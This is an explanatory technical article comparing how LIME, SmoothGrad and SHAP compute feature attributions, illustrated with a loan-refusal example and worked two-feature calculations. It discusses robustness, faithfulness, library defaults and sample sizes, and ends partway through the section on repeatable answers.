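# LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP compared: robustness, understandability and usability

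## What are post-hoc explanations, and how can three of them be compared?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, produced after training and without changing the model. LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP each explain one prediction at a time. Researchers introduced them in 2016 and 2017. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) counts LIME and SHAP among the explanation techniques most widely used in real-world applications. Erick Galinkin compared the three methods in 2022 and concluded that trusting and adopting them may be worse than not using them at all.

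### A refused loan

Suppose a bank has records of several thousand past loans. A program adjusts the internal numbers of a mathematical function until its outputs fit those records, and the adjusted function is the trained model. The model takes a few facts about an applicant, called features, and predicts the probability that the applicant will repay. The features are the debt ratio, the number of late payments, the average age of the applicant's accounts and the number of accounts in good standing. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists much the same features for the credit models of the credit-scoring company FICO. For one applicant the model's output is 0.52, and the bank refuses her because it lends only above 0.60.

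A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its part in one prediction. If the model's average output over past applicants is 0.70, this applicant stands 0.18 below the average, and an attribution might divide the gap like this (the figures are imaginary):

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −0.14 |
| Late payments | −0.09 |
| Average age of accounts | +0.03 |
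| Accounts in good standing | +0.02 |

A minus sign marks a feature that lowered the output, so in this explanation the debt ratio accounts for most of the reduction. Only SHAP is designed to give scores that add up to the gap in this way. LIME and SmoothGrad scores measure something different, although they look much the same in a bar chart.

Lenders have a practical reason to want such a list. The CFPB, the US federal regulator of consumer finance, states in its commentary on the lending rules that a creditor must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, without specifying how many. An attribution sorted by size seems to supply these reasons, but post-hoc explanations can also take other forms. Lipton lists explanations in words and by example, and *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes a technique that finds the border cases nearest to a rejected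 applicant, which show how close she came to getting the loan.

### Models that people can read directly

The bank could have avoided the question by choosing a simpler model, such as a scorecard that starts every applicant at 100 points and subtracts ten for each late payment. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. According to Lipton, FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and gave interpretability as one reason. Large neural networks cannot be read this way. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* adopts the term "inference opacity" for cases where even experts cannot tell, by inspecting a model, why a given input leads to a given output.

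Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models instead of separate explanations when the stakes are high. She reasons that a separate explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot know which cases those are. She also argues that readable models are not necessarily less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but by her account a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) makes a similar case for lending.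 Most algorithms should perform about equally well on its FICO dataset, which has 23 features that are each meaningful in themselves, so the team built a readable model from the start.

However, Lipton points out that a linear model with a great many weights, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *No silver bullet* adds that the reasons a person reads off a decision tree can include any number of features that the prediction did not need. Rudin's advice seems sound for the loan example, which has four features, but it is harder to apply to images. She grants that deep learning has brought major performance gains there, but holds that designers can build some interpretability into those models too.

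Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, while a local explanation concerns one prediction and its surroundings. Late payments might be the most important factor across the bank's customers but play no part in the refusal of someone who has always paid on time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, settle for local explanations partly because complex models cannot yet be described in a way that is both correct everywhere and simple enough to read. SmoothGrad and SHAP, in their basic form, are also local.

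### The three methods in outline

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input, called perturbations, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this simple model are the scores.

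*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) builds on a common technique for image classifiers, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the model's score for a class. The resulting maps tend to look speckled. To reduce this, SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps.

Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". It compares the model's output when a feature is present with its output when that feature is treated as absent. It does this over many combinations of the other features and averages the differences. The averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players.

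LIME and the general form of SHAP need only the model's outputs. SmoothGrad needs the model's gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes with each input. The bank could therefore apply SmoothGrad to a neural network but not to an ordinary decision tree.

### Galinkin's criteria and verdict

Galinkin judged the three methods by their robustness, understandability and usability, and defined each term more narrowly than in everyday use.

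Robustness covers sample complexity and stability. Sample complexity is the number of perturbations, gradients or feature combinations that a method needs to come within a stated error of the answer it would reach with unlimited computation. Stability can refer to rerun variation or input stability. Rerun variation is the change in an explanation when someone runs the same method again on the same model and input. LIME is prone to it by design because, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* notes, each call generates a new set of altered copies. If the bank explains the refusal on Monday and again on Tuesday, the debt ratio and late payments might swap places in order of importance. Input stability is the degree to which nearby inputs receive similar explanations, for example two applicants whose accounts differ in age by only a month. Higher input stability is not always better, because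 if the model treats those two applicants very differently, an explanation that stayed the same would hide the difference.

By understandability, Galinkin means that explanations are consistent with what users expect. Much of the literature calls a closely related property plausibility, the degree to which an explanation agrees with what a person expects. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the parts of the input that an explanation highlights with the parts that human annotators marked, or by asking people directly. But a good explanation of a bad model should surprise people. Lipton describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively. A correct explanation of that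 model would have been valuable because it contradicted what doctors expect.

Usability, in this comparison, means that an explanation lets someone modify the model. If the bank's developers found a high score for the customer number, they could retrain the model without that column. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset with this flaw, where the patient's identification number correlated heavily with the outcome. The criterion suits developers but is of little use to the refused applicant, who cannot change the model and wants to know what to change about her finances.

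Galinkin found current explanation methods insufficient on these criteria, and made the stronger claim that trusting them may do more harm than having no explanations. His paper is a short literature review with no new experiments, so its conclusions can be no stronger than the evidence it reviews. Supporting the stronger claim also requires studies that compare people who have explanations with people who do not.

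### Faithfulness

Robustness, understandability and usability do not directly measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can easily have one without the other.

An explanation program could ignore the bank's model and print the same scores for every refused applicant, with late payments at the top. Its rerun variation would be zero, similar applicants would get identical explanations, and loan officers, who expect late payments to count, would find the result sensible. The program would do well on robustness and understandability even though its output contains no information about the model.

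A serious attempt at explanation can fail in a similar way. Suppose the bank's model uses only the debt ratio and the age of accounts, but people with high debts also tend to pay late. A surrogate model, meaning a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, might then reproduce most of the refusals from late payments alone. Rudin describes the same error in criminal justice, where an explanation can reproduce a risk model's predictions using race, although the model uses only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Whether LIME, SmoothGrad or SHAP would make this mistake depends on how each of them alters the input. An applicant who relied on such an explanation could pay every bill on time for a year, leave her debts as they are, and get the same refusal. A developer who deleted the late-payments column would find the predictions unchanged. Usability is therefore the closest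 of Galinkin's criteria to a test of whether an explanation is true, provided that somebody makes the change and measures the result.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a risk score with an explanation and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the same concern about deceived users. If Galinkin's stronger claim is true, it is most likely true of plausible but unfaithful explanations, since an explanation that people find absurd will mislead few of them.

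The distinction also matters in law. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check, according to heise online's *ECJ* report. The CJEU, the European Union's highest court, ruled in February 2025 that the company responsible for the credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which a believable reason that played no part in the result would hardly do. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, notes that the duty extends to any discrepancy between the actual profile and the one the company communicated.

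Faithfulness is difficult to test because nobody has an independent record of a complex model's reasoning to compare with the explanation. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for their maps, so they inspected them by eye and checked, among other things, whether the highlights fell on the object in the picture, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. They acknowledged that the speckle in the raw maps might accurately describe what the network does, in which case smoothing would make the maps clearer but less faithful. Stability is also a poor substitute for faithfulness. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared explanations with reference scores for two simple kinds of model, and found that LIME was the least robust of the three methods tested but the most accurate on two measures of similarity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with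 Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there will always be an input for which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or in a given region of inputs. For the bank, a method might be faithful enough for ordinary applicants but unreliable for the few with unusual histories.

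Another measure, simulatability, tests people without asking for their opinion of the explanation. It is a person's ability to predict the model's output, measured with and without an explanation. (Lipton used the word earlier for a property of the model, namely that a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time.) *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, people get an input and an explanation and must predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they get the input, the output and the explanation, and must predict what the model will do with a changed input, such as whether it would approve an applicant if her debt ratio fell by a third. Such experiments can include a condition with no explanation, which Galinkin's stronger claim needs for comparison. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026)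 repeats the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, with a human or a language model doing the predicting. With human subjects, however, a poor result is ambiguous, because people can misread a correct explanation.

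## How do LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP compute their scores?

Whether a score is correct, and whether a reader has misread it, depends on what the score measures. The differences between LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP scores appear even in a model with two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1.5·x₁ + x₂² + x₁·x₂

The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 3.5. LIME and SHAP also need some way of treating a feature as absent, and in this example an absent feature takes the value 0. The input then has four versions:

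| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The term x₁·x₂ adds 1 to the output only when both features are present, so a method must either divide that 1 between the features or count it twice.

### LIME

LIME first translates the input into parts that a person would recognise and that can each be on or off. Ribeiro and colleagues call this the interpretable representation and keep it separate from the features the model uses. For a text, the parts are words, even if the model turns each word into a long list of numbers. For a photograph, they are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. For a table, the LIME library by default divides each numerical column into quartiles, and a feature counts as on when its value in an altered copy falls into the same quartile as the original value. In the loan example, the score for the debt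 ratio would therefore describe the effect of being in the applicant's quartile instead of one of the other three, but not the effect of her debt ratio falling by one percentage point.

The procedure then has five steps:

1. Draw a random pattern of parts to leave on. In the original version, the number of parts to draw is itself random.
2. Turn the pattern back into an input that the model accepts, for example by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing patches.
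3. Run the model on this copy and record the output.
4. Give the copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. After many copies, fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the on/off patterns. Its weights are the scores.

Written as a formula, the explanation is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model, x is the input, and G is a family of simple models, usually linear ones. "Argmin" means that LIME chooses the g for which the expression in brackets is smallest. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

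L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this sum over all the copies, z′ is an on/off pattern and z is the corresponding altered input. The weight πₓ(z) is the proximity kernel, exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations with at most K features and to infinity for longer ones, which makes K a hard limit. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they choose them with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fit the weights of the chosen features by least squares.

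By default, the current library instead fits the surrogate with ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights a little. It also selects features without the lasso. For explanations of up to six features, it adds them one at a time, and for longer ones it keeps those with the largest weights. LIME's documentation gives defaults of 5,000 copies for tables and texts and 1,000 for images. For tables, the kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

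For numerical columns, LIME by default draws random values centred on the column's average in the training data, according to its documentation, though users can centre them on the input instead. With the default, the copies made to explain one refusal would be spread around the typical applicant, and only the kernel would make the explanation local. Other libraries have quite different settings. Xplique, a toolbox from DEEL-AI, makes only 150 copies by default and uses a kernel width of 45. According to its documentation, users should adapt the width to the size of their inputs, because otherwise all the similarities come out close to zero.

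The two-feature example has only four on/off patterns, so LIME can use all of them without random sampling. If distance is the straight-line distance between patterns and σ is about 1.2, the kernel gives the original a weight of 1, each copy with one feature off a weight of 1/2, and the copy with both off a weight of 1/4. The surrogate is w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are 1 or 0, and it is fitted without a penalty.

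Let e₁₁, e₁₀, e₀₁ and e₀₀ be the surrogate's errors (true output minus predicted output) on the four rows of the table. A weighted least-squares fit makes three weighted sums of these errors equal to zero:

- for w₁, over the rows where x₁ is on: e₁₁ + ½·e₁₀ = 0
- for w₂, over the rows where x₂ is on: e₁₁ + ½·e₀₁ = 0
- for w₀, over all rows: e₁₁ + ½·e₁₀ + ½·e₀₁ + ¼·e₀₀ = 0

Therefore e₁₀ and e₀₁ both equal −2·e₁₁, and e₀₀ equals 4·e₁₁. The surrogate's weights cancel out of e₁₁ − e₁₀ − e₀₁ + e₀₀, so it equals 3.5 − 1.5 − 1.0 + 0 = 1. This gives 9·e₁₁ = 1, so e₁₁ = 1/9. Substituting these errors back gives w₀ = −4/9, w₁ = 1.5 + 2/3 ≈ 2.17 and w₂ = 1.0 + 2/3 ≈ 1.67. LIME's scores are about (2.17, 1.67), and x₁ ranks first.

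The surrogate predicts −0.44 + 2.17 + 1.67 ≈ 3.39 at the original input, slightly below the true 3.5. No straight-line formula can match all four outputs, so LIME spreads the error among them in proportions that depend on the kernel. With a very narrow kernel, only the original and its two closest copies matter, and the scores approach 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5 and 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0. A very wide kernel weights all four rows equally, giving scores of 2.0 and 1.5. Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe LIME's choices of kernel, loss and penalty as heuristic, and one consequence is that the scores can vary this much for the same model and input.

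LIME also reports R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In the example, R² is about 0.97. A low value would indicate that the model is too curved near this input for a linear summary. However, R² does not show everything that the on/off parts leave out. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone is in every superpixel, so no pattern of missing superpixels can express the reason for the label.

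### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad starts from the gradient and does not remove anything from the input. For an image classifier that gives a class the score S, the gradient forms a sensitivity map, M(x) = ∂S/∂x, with one value for each pixel and colour channel.

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle in these maps came from rates that fluctuate over tiny distances. To test this, they took one image and moved in a straight line to a second image that looks identical to a human. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the rates for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed sharply. If a rate depends so much on an invisible change, they argued, an average over the surroundings should be more meaningful than the rate at one point. SmoothGrad estimates this average from n noisy copies:

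M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), where the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

SmoothGrad's noise level is σ divided by the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. For pixels that run from 0 to 255, a 10% noise level means that σ is 25.5. On photographs classified by Google's Inception network, noise levels of 10–20% gave the best balance between keeping the map sharp and preserving the structure of the original image. The maps hardly changed after about 50 noisy copies. The researchers chose both numbers by looking at the maps, and they note that the ideal noise level depends on the input.

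Not every library follows these recommendations. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, has a SmoothGrad tool called *NoiseTunnel*, whose defaults have been five copies and a standard deviation of 1.0. For an image with values between 0 and 1, that standard deviation equals the whole range. The newer Captum source code still defaults to five copies. DEEL-AI's Xplique is closer to the original, with 50 copies and a standard deviation of 0.2. A reader therefore can't tell from "SmoothGrad with default settings" how many copies or how much noise was used.

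Noise can also create inputs that could not exist. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies fall outside the valid range, and attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to them, as much as 12.6% by its measure. For example, a pure white pixel is already at the maximum, so half of its noisy versions will be brighter than white. In the loan example, a noisy copy could have −1 late payments.

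For the two-feature model, the rates of change are

∂f/∂x₁ = 1.5 + x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = 2·x₂ + x₁

At (1, 1) the rates are 2.5 and 3.0. Suppose SmoothGrad makes two noisy copies, (1.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.3). The rates are (2.4, 3.0) at the first copy and (2.8, 3.5) at the second, so the averages are (2.6, 3.25). With more copies, the positive and negative noise cancels out. Both rates are straight-line functions of x₁ and x₂, so their average over the noise equals their value at the average copy, (1, 1). SmoothGrad therefore gives (2.5, 3.0) in expectation at any noise level. It ranks x₂ first, while LIME ranks x₁ first, because SmoothGrad measures the effect of small changes around the input and LIME in this example measures the effect of setting features to 0.

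SmoothGrad does little about saturation, although Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, presents it as a response to both saturation and noisy gradients. Saturation occurs when a feature has a strong effect overall but the output has levelled off at the current input. For example, the bank's network might give everyone with a debt ratio above 0.6 about the same low probability. For an applicant with a ratio of 0.8, the gradient is then close to zero even though her debts are the reason for the refusal. Most of the noisy copies also have ratios above 0.6, so averaging their gradients helps little. Smilkov and colleagues mention saturation only as a problem that other methods, such as Integrated Gradients, try to solve.

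SmoothGrad's averaging step can be combined with other explanation methods because it does not depend on how each map is made. Smilkov and colleagues also averaged maps from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, another gradient method, and both looked more coherent. Galinkin reasonably describes SmoothGrad as an extension of other explanation methods. In this comparison, as in his, SmoothGrad means averaging plain gradients.

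### SHAP

SHAP treats the features as players who join a team one after another. A coalition S is a subset of features kept at their real values while the others are absent, and v(S) is the output expected from the model when only those features are known. The score of feature i is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in coalition S, and the sum runs over every coalition that does not contain feature i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins the coalition. The first bracket is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the formula averages the feature's contribution over all orders.

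With two features there are two orders. If x₁ joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1.5, and x₂ then adds the remaining 2.0. If x₂ joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1.0, and x₁ then adds 2.5. The averages are

φ₁ = (1.5 + 2.5)/2 = 2.0 and φ₂ = (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5

The scores add up to 3.5, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither. The x₁·x₂ term contributes 1 to this difference, and each feature gets half of that.

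The calculation grows quickly because each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions. The loan model's four features can join in 24 orders and form 16 coalitions, while twenty features would form more than a million coalitions.

#### Background data

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP's software fills in absent features with values from background data, a set of reference rows that the user supplies. The example above had a single background row, (0, 0). If that row is changed to (0.5, 0.5) and the model and input stay the same, the output is 1.25 with both features absent and 2.25 with either one present. Each feature adds 1.0 if it joins first and 1.25 if it joins second, so both features score 1.125.

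SHAP scores are always relative to the background. The refused applicant's scores add up to −0.18 because the average output over past applicants is 0.70. If the bank used only approved applicants as its background, the average would be higher, and the scores would add up to a more negative number.

The software also simplifies the original definition. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, so the values filled in for absent features should be typical of cases that share the known ones. If only an applicant's large debts are known, the filled-in number of late payments should come mostly from other people with large debts. This is difficult to estimate, so the general method assumes that the features are independent and takes late payments from every row of the background data, including people with almost no debt. Some of the resulting combinations may be unlike any real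 applicant.

#### The three properties

Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley formula with three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores, together with a base value for when nothing is known, add up exactly to the model's output. LIME lacked this property in the example, where its surrogate gave 3.39 instead of 3.5. Missingness means that a feature missing from the original input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's score cannot fall. For example, if the bank retrained its model and accounts in good standing now raised the output more in every coalition, a consistent method could not give them a lower score.

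Among methods whose scores add up in this way, only Shapley values have all three properties. The proof builds on earlier results in game theory. This is a strong argument for the averaging rule, but it holds for a given way of treating features as absent. Both (2.0, 1.5) and (1.125, 1.125) satisfy the theorem, each for its own background, so the theorem can't be used to choose between them.

#### KernelSHAP

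KernelSHAP is the model-agnostic way of estimating these scores. Lundberg and Lee found that a LIME-style regression on coalitions produces exact Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and uses a particular weight for each coalition:

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. For the four loan features, coalitions of one or three features have a weight of 1/4, and coalitions of two have a weight of 1/8. LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, while KernelSHAP also gives more weight to copies in which almost every feature is absent. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the regression must reproduce their outputs exactly, which guarantees local accuracy.

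The two-feature example can confirm the result. The infinite weights require a base value of 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 3.5. The two remaining coalitions, {x₁} and {x₂}, each have a weight of 1/2, so the regression minimises

½·(1.5 − φ₁)² + ½·(1.0 − φ₂)²

Replacing φ₂ with 3.5 − φ₁ turns the second term into ½·(φ₁ − 2.5)². The sum is smallest when φ₁ is 2.0, halfway between 1.5 and 2.5. That leaves 1.5 for φ₂, so the regression gives the same scores as the averaging formula.

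KernelSHAP samples coalitions when there are too many to try them all. By default, the library allows 2,048 model evaluations per prediction, plus two for every feature. Sampling is unnecessary for tables with few features. According to R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP*, an R implementation gives exact values for up to eight features, given the chosen background data.

Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's KernelSHAP has by default selected the top ten features before estimating the scores. A lender who wanted scores for all 23 features of the FICO dataset would need to change this setting.

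#### TreeSHAP

Many models for tabular data are collections of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents a much faster method for these models, which uses the structure of the trees to calculate SHAP values without sampling coalitions.

Their paper uses a small example to show how a tree handles absent features. A model outputs a risk score of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The tree splits on fever first and then on cough, and equal numbers of training patients reach each of its four leaves. If neither symptom is known, the expected output is the average of the leaves, 20. If only the fever is known, the program takes the "fever" branch and averages the two leaves below it, which gives 40. If only the cough is known, the program follows both fever branches and again gets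 40. For a patient with both symptoms, adding fever raises the expected output by 20 if it is added first and by 40 if it is added after cough. SHAP averages the two and gives fever 30 points, and cough gets the same.

An older method for trees, known as Saabas after its inventor, uses only the order in which the tree splits on features. The expected output rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and from 40 to 80 at the cough split, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Suppose the model now adds 10 points for every patient with a cough, and the new tree splits on cough first. The expected output starts at 25, rises to 50 for a cough and then to 90 for a fever, so Saabas gives cough 25 and fever 40. Cough now has a larger effect on the model's output, but its score has fallen from 40 to 25. Consistency rules out this kind of error, and SHAP's score for cough rises from 30 to 35 while fever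 stays at 30.

Trying every coalition on every tree takes time proportional to T·L·2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in a tree and M is the number of features. TreeSHAP reduces this to T·L·D², where D is the maximum depth. It goes through each tree once and tracks the proportion of coalitions that would reach each leaf. It records coalitions of different sizes separately because the Shapley formula gives them different weights. With 100 features, 2ᴹ is about 10³⁰, while D² for trees of depth 10 is 100. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a 100-feature model of 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

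They also separate the effect of a pair of features from the effects of each one alone. In the two-feature example, the joint effect is 3.5 − 1.5 − 1.0 + 0 = 1. This leaves 1.5 for x₁ and 1.0 for x₂ on their own, which matches the model's formula. Ordinary SHAP scores don't show this split because they include half of the joint effect in each feature's score.

TreeSHAP has two versions, which can give different scores. The one described above uses the number of training rows that went down each branch as its background. The other, called "interventional" in the software, replaces absent features with values from a separate dataset and ignores how the features depend on one another. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that this version runs by default whenever the user supplies such a dataset. Its run time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and SHAP's documentation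 suggests using 100 to 1,000. TreeSHAP is exact in that it has no sampling error, but its scores still depend on the version and the background.

### Model access and units

| | LIME | SmoothGrad | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Outputs | Gradients | Outputs (KernelSHAP) or tree structure (TreeSHAP) |
| What a score measures | Weight of a part in a local linear fit | Average rate of change near the input | Average change in output when the feature joins a coalition |
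| Unit | Output | Output per unit of the feature | Output |
| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | 2.17, 1.67 | 2.5, 3.0 | 2.0, 1.5 |
| Sum of the scores | 3.83 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

In his summary table, Galinkin classes LIME and SHAP as model-agnostic and SmoothGrad as not. For SHAP, this is correct of KernelSHAP, but the fast versions only work with particular types of model. He also describes SmoothGrad as specifically useful for convolutional networks, the usual kind of image classifier, but it can be used with other models too. For example, Interpreto, a library for language models, adds SmoothGrad's noise to the lists of numbers that represent the words and combines the resulting gradients into one score per token (a word or part of a word).

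The difference in units matters even for the scorecard that subtracts ten points for each late payment. For an applicant with three late payments, the gradient is −10, the effect of one more late payment. If the average applicant in the background data has one late payment, the SHAP score is −10 × (3 − 1) = −20, the effect of having three instead of one. Both numbers are correct, but it would be wrong to read the gradient as the total points lost to late payments.

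SmoothGrad scores also depend on the units of each feature. If the bank recorded income in cents instead of dollars, the gradient for income would be 100 times smaller, although the predictions would be the same. This matters more for a loan application that combines ratios, counts and ages than for an image, where every pixel uses the same scale.

For classifiers built with the tree library XGBoost, SHAP's default scores add up to log-odds rather than a probability. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 0.52 corresponds to log-odds of about 0.08, and 0.70 corresponds to about 0.85, so a gap of 0.18 in probability becomes a gap of about 0.77 in log-odds. A loan officer who did not know this might think that the debt ratio had lowered the applicant's probability far more than it did.

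### Forms of display

Galinkin's table marks SmoothGrad and SHAP as "visualizable" but not LIME. He writes that LIME has no natural visualisation and that SHAP does not produce heat maps on images. The original papers contradict both statements.

Ribeiro and colleagues show LIME explanations of texts as bar charts and highlight the important words in the text, using a different colour for each class. For images, they leave the ten chosen superpixels visible and grey out the rest. In one of their example photographs, the Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32. The superpixels that LIME kept for this label included the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand. The current library can still draw bar charts, highlight words and mark superpixels.

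Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper includes pixel maps of handwritten digits, in which red areas raise the probability of a class and blue areas lower it. The SHAP library has a function for plotting scores on images. For photographs, its example *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition* uses an approach closer to LIME's. It hides regions of the picture by filling them in from their surroundings, and recommends 300 to 500 model evaluations to get enough detail.

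Galinkin justifies his judgement of LIME by arguing that a plot of its weights describes the surrogate, not how the larger model made its prediction. That is a fair warning, but it concerns faithfulness, not whether LIME's results can be plotted. It also applies to KernelSHAP, whose scores are the coefficients of a local linear regression, according to SHAP's documentation. If this is a reason to mark LIME down, SHAP should lose its mark too.

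How these pictures are drawn probably matters more to a viewer than whether a picture is available. By default, LIME's image function selects five superpixels that all support the label, so a viewer sees no evidence against the label unless the programmer changes the setting.

SmoothGrad maps require even more decisions. Gradients can be positive or negative, and Smilkov and colleagues found that maps of photographs were clearer when they ignored the sign. They suggest this is because the sign depends on the background. For example, a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. Without the sign, the map no longer shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the class score. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the highest values at around the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise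 leave the rest of the map almost black.

Some researchers multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. This makes sense in a linear model, where a feature's weight times its value is its contribution to the output. On images, it tends to produce sharper maps, but some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph and not from the model. It can also hide the object completely. If black pixels have the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognised the ball correctly.

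## How many model evaluations does each method need for a repeatable answer?

Results can vary between runs because each run uses a different random sample. LIME and SmoothGrad sample altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP samples coalitions of features unless it can try them all. SHAP users with large datasets often pick the background rows at random too.

A programmer can hide this variation between runs by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random draws, so that every run gives the same explanation. But the scores would be no closer to the answer the method would reach with unlimited computation, and another seed might put a different feature first. A usefully repeatable answer should hardly depend on the seed, which requires a large enough sample. The error of an average usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes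 four times as many samples.

### The shared answer of C-LIME and SmoothGrad

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) calculate how large a sample SmoothGrad and C-LIME (continuous LIME) need. C-LIME is a simplified version of LIME for numerical features. It draws its copies from a normal distribution centred on the input and fits a linear model to the outputs by ordinary least squares. It omits LIME's on/off parts, quartiles and complexity penalty, and gives every copy the same weight because most copies are already close to the input.

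Their main theorem is that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected explanation if they use the same normal distribution:

SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

Here a is a copy of the input x with random noise added, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the model's output. If every feature gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the score of feature i is cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ². C-LIME doesn't calculate gradients, but on average it gives the same scores as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

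The proof is short for a model with one feature. C-LIME's formula is the slope of a least-squares line, which is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. SmoothGrad's expected score is the average slope of f over the noise, ∫ f′(a)·p(a) da, where p is the normal density. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p and gives −∫ f(a)·p′(a) da. For a normal density, p′(a) equals −(a − x)/σ² · p(a), so the integral becomes the average of (a − x)·f(a), divided by σ². This is the covariance divided by the variance, the same formula as C-LIME's. Statisticians call this result Stein's lemma, and Agarwal and colleagues use its version for many features.

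Integration by parts only works in this way if the output has no jumps. A decision tree's output is flat between splits and jumps at each one, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, but C-LIME would still give a nonzero slope. The theorem is therefore useful for neural networks but not for the tree models that many lenders use.

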